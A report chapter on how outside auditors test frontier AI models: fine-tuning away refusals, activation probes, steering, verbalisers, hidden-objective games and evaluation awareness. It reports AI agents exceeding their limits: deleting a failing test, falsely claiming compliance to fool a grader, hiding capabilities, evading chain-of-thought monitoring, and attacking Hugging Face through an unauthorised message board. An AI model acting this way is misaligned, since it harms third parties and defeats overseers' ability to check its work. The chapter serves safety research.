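In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which let anyone fine-tune it. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

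The researchers first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusals to nearly zero, without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already rated below "High", its threshold for serious risk. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

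Retraining raised biology scores substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert score of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed that knowledge. Even so, the retrained version beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

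Cyber training helped very little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI also tried other methods, but none added more than four points. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would attract attention on a live network.

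According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area. That conclusion depends on o3's own rating being correct and on attackers having no better methods than OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data were limited and their tools were basic. They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open models that they had not retrained in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous. But they warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because several releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot.

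Few outside auditors could have repeated this test before release. They would have needed control over the training objective, OpenAI's training software or an equivalent, expert data, and a large computing budget. Once OpenAI published the weights, auditors no longer needed its permission, but it was too late to influence the decision to release.

### When users cannot fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning may seem to measure the wrong thing for a model that stays on the developer's servers. If customers can only send prompts, they can't use a skill that appears only after fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a capability supports this objection. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they don't count prompts that supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't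 include an entire French dictionary. Skills that only fine-tuning can bring out fall outside this definition, and Oak's 35-point gain shows how much they can add to a score.

The objection fails most clearly for open releases. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, and the developer can't take it back. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand modification, describes cheap methods for removing safeguards and places open models only several months behind closed ones. A developer planning an open release should therefore treat the fine-tuned score as the main result.

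Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The relevant test in such cases uses the same service, including any checks the company applies to customers' training data. If those checks work, an auditor with unrestricted fine-tuning will find dangerous capabilities that a customer couldn't. The auditor may still want that result, in case someone later gets around the checks.

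Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune it as if it were an open model. The argument from theft is strongest when the model would be valuable to a well-funded group and the developer's security is weak. It mainly supports spending more on security, because a fine-tuned model's test score indicates how much damage a theft could do but not how likely one is. It is a weak reason to restrict what ordinary customers can do with prompts.

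The most general reason to use fine-tuning in these tests is that people keep finding better prompts. A developer may sell access to a model for a year or more, while an auditor may have had only a week to test it. Results from Che and colleagues support using fine-tuning as a safety margin against later prompts, but only for skills the model already has. With representation rerouting, the gap between the best prompt attack and the best modification was 38 points. Future prompts might close some of that gap, though nobody has shown that they would close all of it.

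This reply is weaker when training teaches the model something new. The amount of training is a clue to whether it did, since a few examples can unlock a skill but can rarely teach a difficult one. An auditor can also give the same training to a weaker model known to be honest. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught the skill rather than unlocking it. The auditor must also check that the model hasn't just memorised a solution, as the tic-tac-toe result shows.

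Sandbagging is a separate reason for auditors to fine-tune a model, even if users will never be able to. A model that hides a skill during tests could use it later, when it detects no signs of testing. Such a model already has the skill under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, and fine-tuning may be the only practical way to find it.

For a closed model, an auditor can separately report the best score from prompting a helpful-only version and the best score after fine-tuning. The prompting score is closer to the current risk from customers who get past the safeguards, while the fine-tuned score is closer to the risk if the weights are stolen or openly released. A large gap between the two is a reason to repeat the prompting tests as new prompting methods appear.

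### What outside evaluators received in 2026

METR and AISI have both tested 2026 models without their usual safeguards. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI tested Anthropic's models. AISI disabled Anthropic's cyber safeguards and enabled internet access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. A human rejected the code, and AISI said the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

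Evaluators also test the safeguards, which requires keeping the filters switched on. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards and on attacks by other outside testers.

An auditor that gets access to one model may not get access to the next. In September 2026, eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

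## Reading and steering a model's internal activations

Fine-tuning can reveal a skill that a model did not use in a test, but it reveals little about why the model did not use it. An auditor can look for the reason in the model's activations. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game did not trust the results from their activation detectors. How much an auditor should trust such results depends on how the tool produces them.

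### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model recognises tests. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, one of which adds a phrase such as "this is a test". The auditor then runs every prompt through the model, records the activation *v* at the same layer each time, and takes the difference between the two averages, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender:

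*u* = average *v* for test prompts − average *v* for ordinary prompts

The score for a new prompt is *v* · *u*. If test prompts score 5 on average and ordinary prompts score 1, the auditor might flag any prompt that scores above 3. Anthropic built a probe from averages this way for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

The auditor only has to read activations from one layer, which is grey-box access. But the probe may pick up some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as more formal wording. Most of its alarms may also be false if what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in one turn out of 1,000, and a probe catches 90% of those turns and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 turns it will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be right.

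### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into parts without a list of concepts to start from. It approximates each activation as a sum:

*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is at the moment. The constant *b* is the same for every activation. In a common version, training minimises

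‖*v* − *v̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where *v̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises the use of many features at once, so most of the *f* values end up at zero, which is why the autoencoder is "sparse".

The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label. In one transcript, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit signed code, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature that Anthropic had labelled as unsafe or risky code was active on and off during the search, and peaked when the model suggested using tools that copy a program's memory.

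An auditor needs activations from a large and varied body of text to train an autoencoder. The developer could supply a trained one instead, but the auditor would miss any features it had failed to learn. In another Mythos Preview transcript, for example, the model deleted a test file that its change had broken. A different tool indicated that the model was thinking about how a grader would react, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for this and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

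### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The auditor picks a direction *d*, often by the same subtraction that produces a probe, and adds a multiple of it:

*v*′ = *v* + α*d*

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. A probe may detect something that the model represents but never uses. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the auditor has evidence that the model uses the direction. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used against hiring bias worked on the same principle.

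Pushing the activations hard enough in any direction will disturb a model, so the auditor also needs controls. Anthropic made its controls from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It set the steering strength at a tenth of the typical size of an activation, roughly the most it could apply before the model's outputs became strange.

Steering can also have unintended effects. When Anthropic suppressed the "risky code" feature, the model stopped searching for credentials and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model identified the danger and refused. In other cases, moderate steering increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it, so an auditor who tried only one strength could draw the wrong conclusion. Steering toward calm emotions made destructive actions more common,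 apparently because the model deliberated less before acting.

### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a newer tool, developed at Anthropic, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, measured by

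1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect pair would score 1, and the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions were more reliable on themes than on details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could test this only on claims about the model's input text, because claims about its reasoning cannot be checked in the same way. The verbaliser might also add inferences of its own.

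The method also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens.

| Tool | What the auditor needs | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from one layer, for prompts the auditor chooses | Grey-box |
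| Sparse autoencoder | The same, plus activations from a large body of text or the developer's finished autoencoder | Grey-box |
| Steering | A way to change activations while the model runs | De facto white-box |
| Verbaliser | The ability to train copies of the model, or the developer's finished verbaliser | De facto white-box |

### The hidden-objective auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human auditors with such tools in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to the documents, the study had found 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that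 it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their flaws.

Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. Later experiments on the same model give some evidence of which kind of access mattered.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have acted as a search engine for incriminating training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

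They then ran the audit again with a verbaliser trained only on generic text. Agents that could talk to the model and use the verbaliser found the hidden objective without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the verbaliser's output described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help.

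This is the best evidence so far that activations can substitute for training data, but it has weaknesses. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents. It identified the objective when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when they used a later layer. They chose the earlier layer because previous research on this model had found the relevant feature there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such research. They also changed the marking rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals.

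Searching the training data was still the easiest method when the agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the early training text often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the verbaliser didn't help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. But the researchers had planted documents that explained the model's misbehaviour in plain English. If a model developed a bad objective by itself, its training data might contain nothing so easy to find.

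### AuditBench

Testing white-box tools on a single model cannot establish whether they help in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using examples of good denials for some and adding penalties for confessing for others.

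The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent's average success rate was 35.5%. The table shows how that average changed when the agent also had one of five white-box tools.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
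|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good denials only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good denials only | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.8 points |

These changes cancel out almost exactly. However, one tool included in the average, steering the model towards honesty, did serious harm. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%. The other four tools show an average gain of about 3 points.

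Three tools that used only queries did much better. The first gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The second had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third wrote the start of the model's answer (51.6%). All three relied on a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, they were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. An ordinary chat window does not allow any of these techniques, so an auditor would have to ask for control over the prompt format. A developer gives away much less by granting this control than by providing activations.

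The poor results for white-box tools partly reflect the agent's lack of skill. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have followed the clue. In another case, the agent discovered a model's scepticism about regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 with each of two of the query tools.

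AuditBench may also make white-box tools look better than they would be in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, and that a fault that developed more gradually might be harder to see. On the other hand, all the hidden behaviours appeared in the models' answers when the auditor asked about the right subject, so the benchmark can't measure how useful activations are when a model behaves well throughout the audit.

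### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so good behaviour in an audit is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, makes this the main argument for white-box access. The most capable models are also likely to be the best at concealing their suspicion. Evaluators should therefore assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result, and look inside the model to correct for it.

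The first evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, so the two changes aren't directly comparable, but in both cases o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned being in a test. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. However, an edit can also add or remove other reasoning, such as the model's thoughts about the rules.

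For this experiment, the auditor needs to read the raw chain of thought and make the model continue from an altered version. Apollo Research points out that this is more than a chat window allows, but a developer could grant it without exposing activations or any other internal values. The o3 result therefore supports access to editable reasoning text, and only indirectly supports white-box access.

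The second piece of evidence does depend on activations. Anthropic used a verbaliser to look for evaluation awareness in automated safety tests of Mythos Preview. Apollo Research cites the result as 6.5% unspoken awareness against 0.8% spoken. *Evaluation Awareness*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, gives the full breakdown by turn:

| Finding | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
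| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Found only in the activations | 6.5% |
| Found only in the text | 0.8% |
| Found in both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, not 0.8%. The verbaliser clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those turns. Anthropic applied it to a single token just before each reply, so it could have missed suspicions that arose later. The 6.5% may therefore be too low, but it may also include false alarms. To check for false alarms, Anthropic ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns from its staff's ordinary coding sessions and found apparent awareness in only seven, or 0.3%. However, Anthropic accepts that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes than in ordinary coding. Anthropic's probe agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

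Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser really tracks awareness, using Claude Opus 4.6. It reported more awareness when they steered the model towards thinking about tests and less when they steered it away. It also reported the same or less awareness after they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. This supports comparisons between one test and another, but not the percentages themselves. The researchers described 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. If the verbaliser wrongly flags a share *q* of tokens independently, the false-alarm rate for a transcript is

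1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

which is about 5% when *q* is 0.1% and about 39% when *q* is 1%. Apollo Research also cites a figure of 16% for unspoken awareness from this tool, and the same caution applies to it.

### The effect of suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises tests might behave the same way if it didn't. Anthropic examined this by steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from the concepts of tests, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved somewhat more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

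These results are milder than Apollo Research's argument might suggest, and they have more than one explanation. In a passage about Opus 4.6 that thezvi quotes, Anthropic suggests that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the same suspicion would arise in real use, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is. thezvi comments that this should not be very hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same activations appear during real attempts at misuse.

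Anthropic reports in later system cards that the problem has continued. According to the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, the model's evaluation awareness was "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 spoke about being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

### Chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra

Auditors have mostly relied on a model's chain of thought to find out whether the model suspects a test or intends to fail it, as METR did with GPT-5. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents. Their concern was justified, since OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information.

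Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 60.9% on this measure compared with 16.1%, according to Forkast. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding the decline in monitorability across most output lengths.

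OpenAI mostly produced these failures by instructing Astra to hide, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and concluded that evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But an auditor learns less from finding nothing suspicious in Astra's chain of thought than from finding nothing suspicious in an older model's. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

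This strengthens the case for access to activations, but it doesn't make the tools that read them more accurate. Apollo Research claims that activations are harder to suppress through training than written outputs. That is plausible as long as developers don't train models to produce harmless-looking activations. If they did, auditors could no longer assume that the activations were more reliable than the text.

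### The interests behind the request

Apollo Research has a commercial interest in wider access, because it evaluates models for AI companies. It asks for access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, tools and activations. It also asks for interfaces that can suppress evaluation awareness, if the developer uses this method in its own tests. More access would help Apollo Research do better work and make its services harder to replace. Developers have an interest in limiting access, because inspections cost money and may produce embarrassing findings.

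Its strongest request is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Anthropic published conclusions about Mythos Preview that it had reached using steering and verbalisers. It chose the layers, the directions and the grading rules, and an outsider who can only query the model cannot check those conclusions. A ready-made interface for steering would only partly solve this. If the developer had chosen a direction that did little to suppress awareness, an outside evaluator using that direction would get the same reassuring result. To check the direction, the evaluator would need to build one independently.

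### What internal evidence adds to a behavioural test

Internal evidence is most useful when a behaviour has several possible explanations. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It might have been deliberately hiding the tool's result, or it might have worked out the answer itself and ignored the tool. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only when the model was writing its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an answer, confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance.

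Auditors can also use activations to decide where to look next. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's output showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An auditor with access to the activations but not the training data could have made a good guess at the cause but not confirmed it in the data.

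Evidence of intent is harder to confirm. In a training exercise, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Anyone who reads the code can see the false statement. According to the verbaliser, the model meant to fool an automated grader, which would be worse than a careless error, but Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader caused the model to add the line.

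A clean reading cannot show that a hazard is absent. How much it lowers the probability of one depends on how often the tool would catch a real problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a tool that raises a false alarm on 10% of honest models. If the tool catches 80% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.4%

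If it catches only 20%, the probability falls to just 9%.

The auditor does not know which of these figures applies. Researchers measure detection rates on models they have planted problems in, and a problem that arises by itself may look different inside the model. The tool may also read the wrong layer or lack a feature for the relevant concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor might represent its trigger in a form that a verbaliser cannot express, even if another method could detect it. If the hazard depends on an input the auditor never tried, the activations that would reveal it may not have occurred during the audit.

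## Training data, internal documents and staff

An auditor has to look outside the model to answer many questions. Researchers could see from the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model mistook some English speakers for Russians, but they found the cause in its training data. The decisive fact in Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of hospital software was that the developer had trained it to predict costs. A model's weights also contain no list of the texts it learned from, no record of the tests it failed before release, and no names of the employees who use it, so an auditor can learn these things only from the company's files and staff.

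Charnock and colleagues divide information about a model into four kinds: training data, deployment configurations, results of internal evaluations, and details of safety measures. They argue that evaluators can use this information to put their own results in context, find blind spots in the company's testing, and verify its safety claims.

### Leaked test questions and missing subjects

Suppose a model correctly answers 120 of the 200 questions in a chemistry test, a score of 60%. The auditor searches the training data and finds 50 of the questions there, with their answers. The model got 48 of those 50 right, but only 72 of the other 150, so its score on questions outside its training data is 48%.

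An auditor who can only query the model could reword the questions and see whether the score falls, but the score might also fall because the new wording is harder. The search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations, so even 48% may be too high.

Training data can also explain a low score. A model may fail a virology test because the developer removed virology papers from its training data. An attacker could put the missing papers in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them, so the low score would be less reassuring than it looks. An auditor needs only a list of the subjects the developer included and excluded to notice this, and even the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels provides one.

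### Audits of public datasets

Researchers were auditing training data before most of the model evaluations in this report, because some of the largest collections were public. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, which contains 400 million web images and their captions, and found pornography, images of rape, ethnic slurs and racist stereotypes. In 2023 Birhane and other colleagues compared LAION-400M's captions with those of a successor about five times as large. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

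In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched a still larger collection, LAION-5B, for images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel relied mainly on software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so he did not have to look at the pictures. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the non-profit that published the collection, took it offline.

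The collection had about 5.85 billion entries, so roughly one in 1.8 million was suspect. If Thiel had drawn 100,000 entries at random, his chance of including any of the 3,226 would have been about 5%. An auditor looking for something this rare needs to search the whole dataset rather than a sample or a summary. Querying the finished image generator could not have established whether the training data contained abusive images either, because a model can combine things it has learned separately and produce such images without having been trained on any.

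A company with a closed model could let the auditor search the training data without handing it over. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to be able to run classifiers over training data, using a language model to sort each example according to a written question. They could then count how often a model had misbehaved during training in a way similar to the incident. As with probes, false alarms could outnumber real cases, so someone would have to check a sample of the hits by hand.

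### Deployment, internal tests and safety measures

Deployment information covers a product's system prompt, tools and settings. It can also cover which models a company's own employees use, and these may be much more capable than any it sells. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

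METR got the productivity estimate from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. It had firmer evidence from benchmark scores, which it used to estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. METR was also confident that training compute had not been growing faster, so it could rule that out as an explanation. An auditor testing Anthropic's public models would not have had the unreleased models' scores or the compute data.

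Internal test results let an auditor challenge the conclusions a company has drawn from them. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some passages removed. METR reviewed the February 2026 report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it received: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The draft was probably the most useful for finding weak points, because the company's own reviewers had already looked for them.

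METR had much more evidence when it reviewed the August report, including the private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for automated research. A reader of the public report could have suspected this but would have had less evidence for it.

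Auditors can learn from details of safety measures which protections a company believes it has, and they can use its records to check whether those protections worked. OpenAI meant to isolate the AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests from each other, but outside investigators read the agents' transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages.

### What an auditor takes on trust

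All of this information comes from the company, which can leave things out or get them wrong. Brundage and colleagues use their four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, using information from the company | Much of what the company says | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for advanced AI |
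| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out deception on anything that matters | No important claim that the company could have faked | Not yet feasible |

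Suppose a company says its AI agents cannot approve their own changes to its code. At AAL-1, an auditor might record this as an assurance, as METR did with OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At AAL-2, the auditor might ask for the approval records and interview engineers. At AAL-3, the auditor would want to check every system in which agents write code, including any the company had not mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the records.

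Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels beyond both current technology and the way companies and auditors now work. They call for a research programme and early trials to make such audits possible at a reasonable cost. The last step in the example shows part of the difficulty. To rule out deception, an auditor must know that the records are complete and that the model being examined is the one in use. No auditor can yet establish either across a whole company.

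Brundage and colleagues warn that even accurate audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This requires someone to notice the change, however, which an auditor will not do once the audit has ended.

### The Hugging Face investigation

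In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack grew out of a set of OpenAI experiments called ExploitGym, which began on 8 July. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, describes tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to solve cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents looked for ways to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort.

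METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by three outsiders whom OpenAI invited: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff answered questions and collected data on request. OpenAI also raised the usual query limits so that the investigators could use its models to analyse the material quickly.

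The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and some described themselves as "sacrificing" their own chances for the "swarm". Hugging Face could have learned of the break-in from its own records, but not why the agents did it, because their reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

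The transcripts were incomplete at first. OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit, but this grew to six days over three visits after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. According to METR (2026), the last visit was on 15 and 16 August, and the fuller set of transcripts greatly strengthened the report. An auditor can look for such gaps by checking whether every agent mentioned in the messages has a transcript, but this won't reveal missing agents that never appear in anyone else's messages.

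Three people could not have read all 70,000 messages in six days. At 30 seconds per message, that would take 583 hours, and working ten hours a day they would have had 180 hours between them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

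They did notice a more ordinary weakness in the AI analysis, which Wijk called "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If an agent wrote that it believed an attack was part of the test, a credulous reviewer might accept the excuse. This weakness is much less likely to distort the counts of agents and messages than claims about what the agents wanted.

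OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which focused on 7 to 13 July. The agents had been breaking through other systems for about two months before anyone realised what they were doing. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth. In a later lawsuit, California's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An investigation of a single week cannot confirm or refute that allegation.

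The transcripts also don't explain how training produced agents that would behave this way. METR has since said that, besides the training-data searches, an investigation of the root cause would require running every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. The strongest evidence would come from removing part of the training data, training again and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared. For a large model that could be extremely expensive, and only the developer could do it.

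OpenAI removed some confidential information from the published report. The investigators said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident had affected their judgment about what to write and redact. Even without a right to veto a report, a company has some influence over it if it can decline to invite the investigator back.

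### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, which is impossible for a tester who receives it a week before release. They can also ask staff about undocumented decisions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can ask for a document only after learning it exists, and colleagues often mention documents in passing.

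In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should carry it out.

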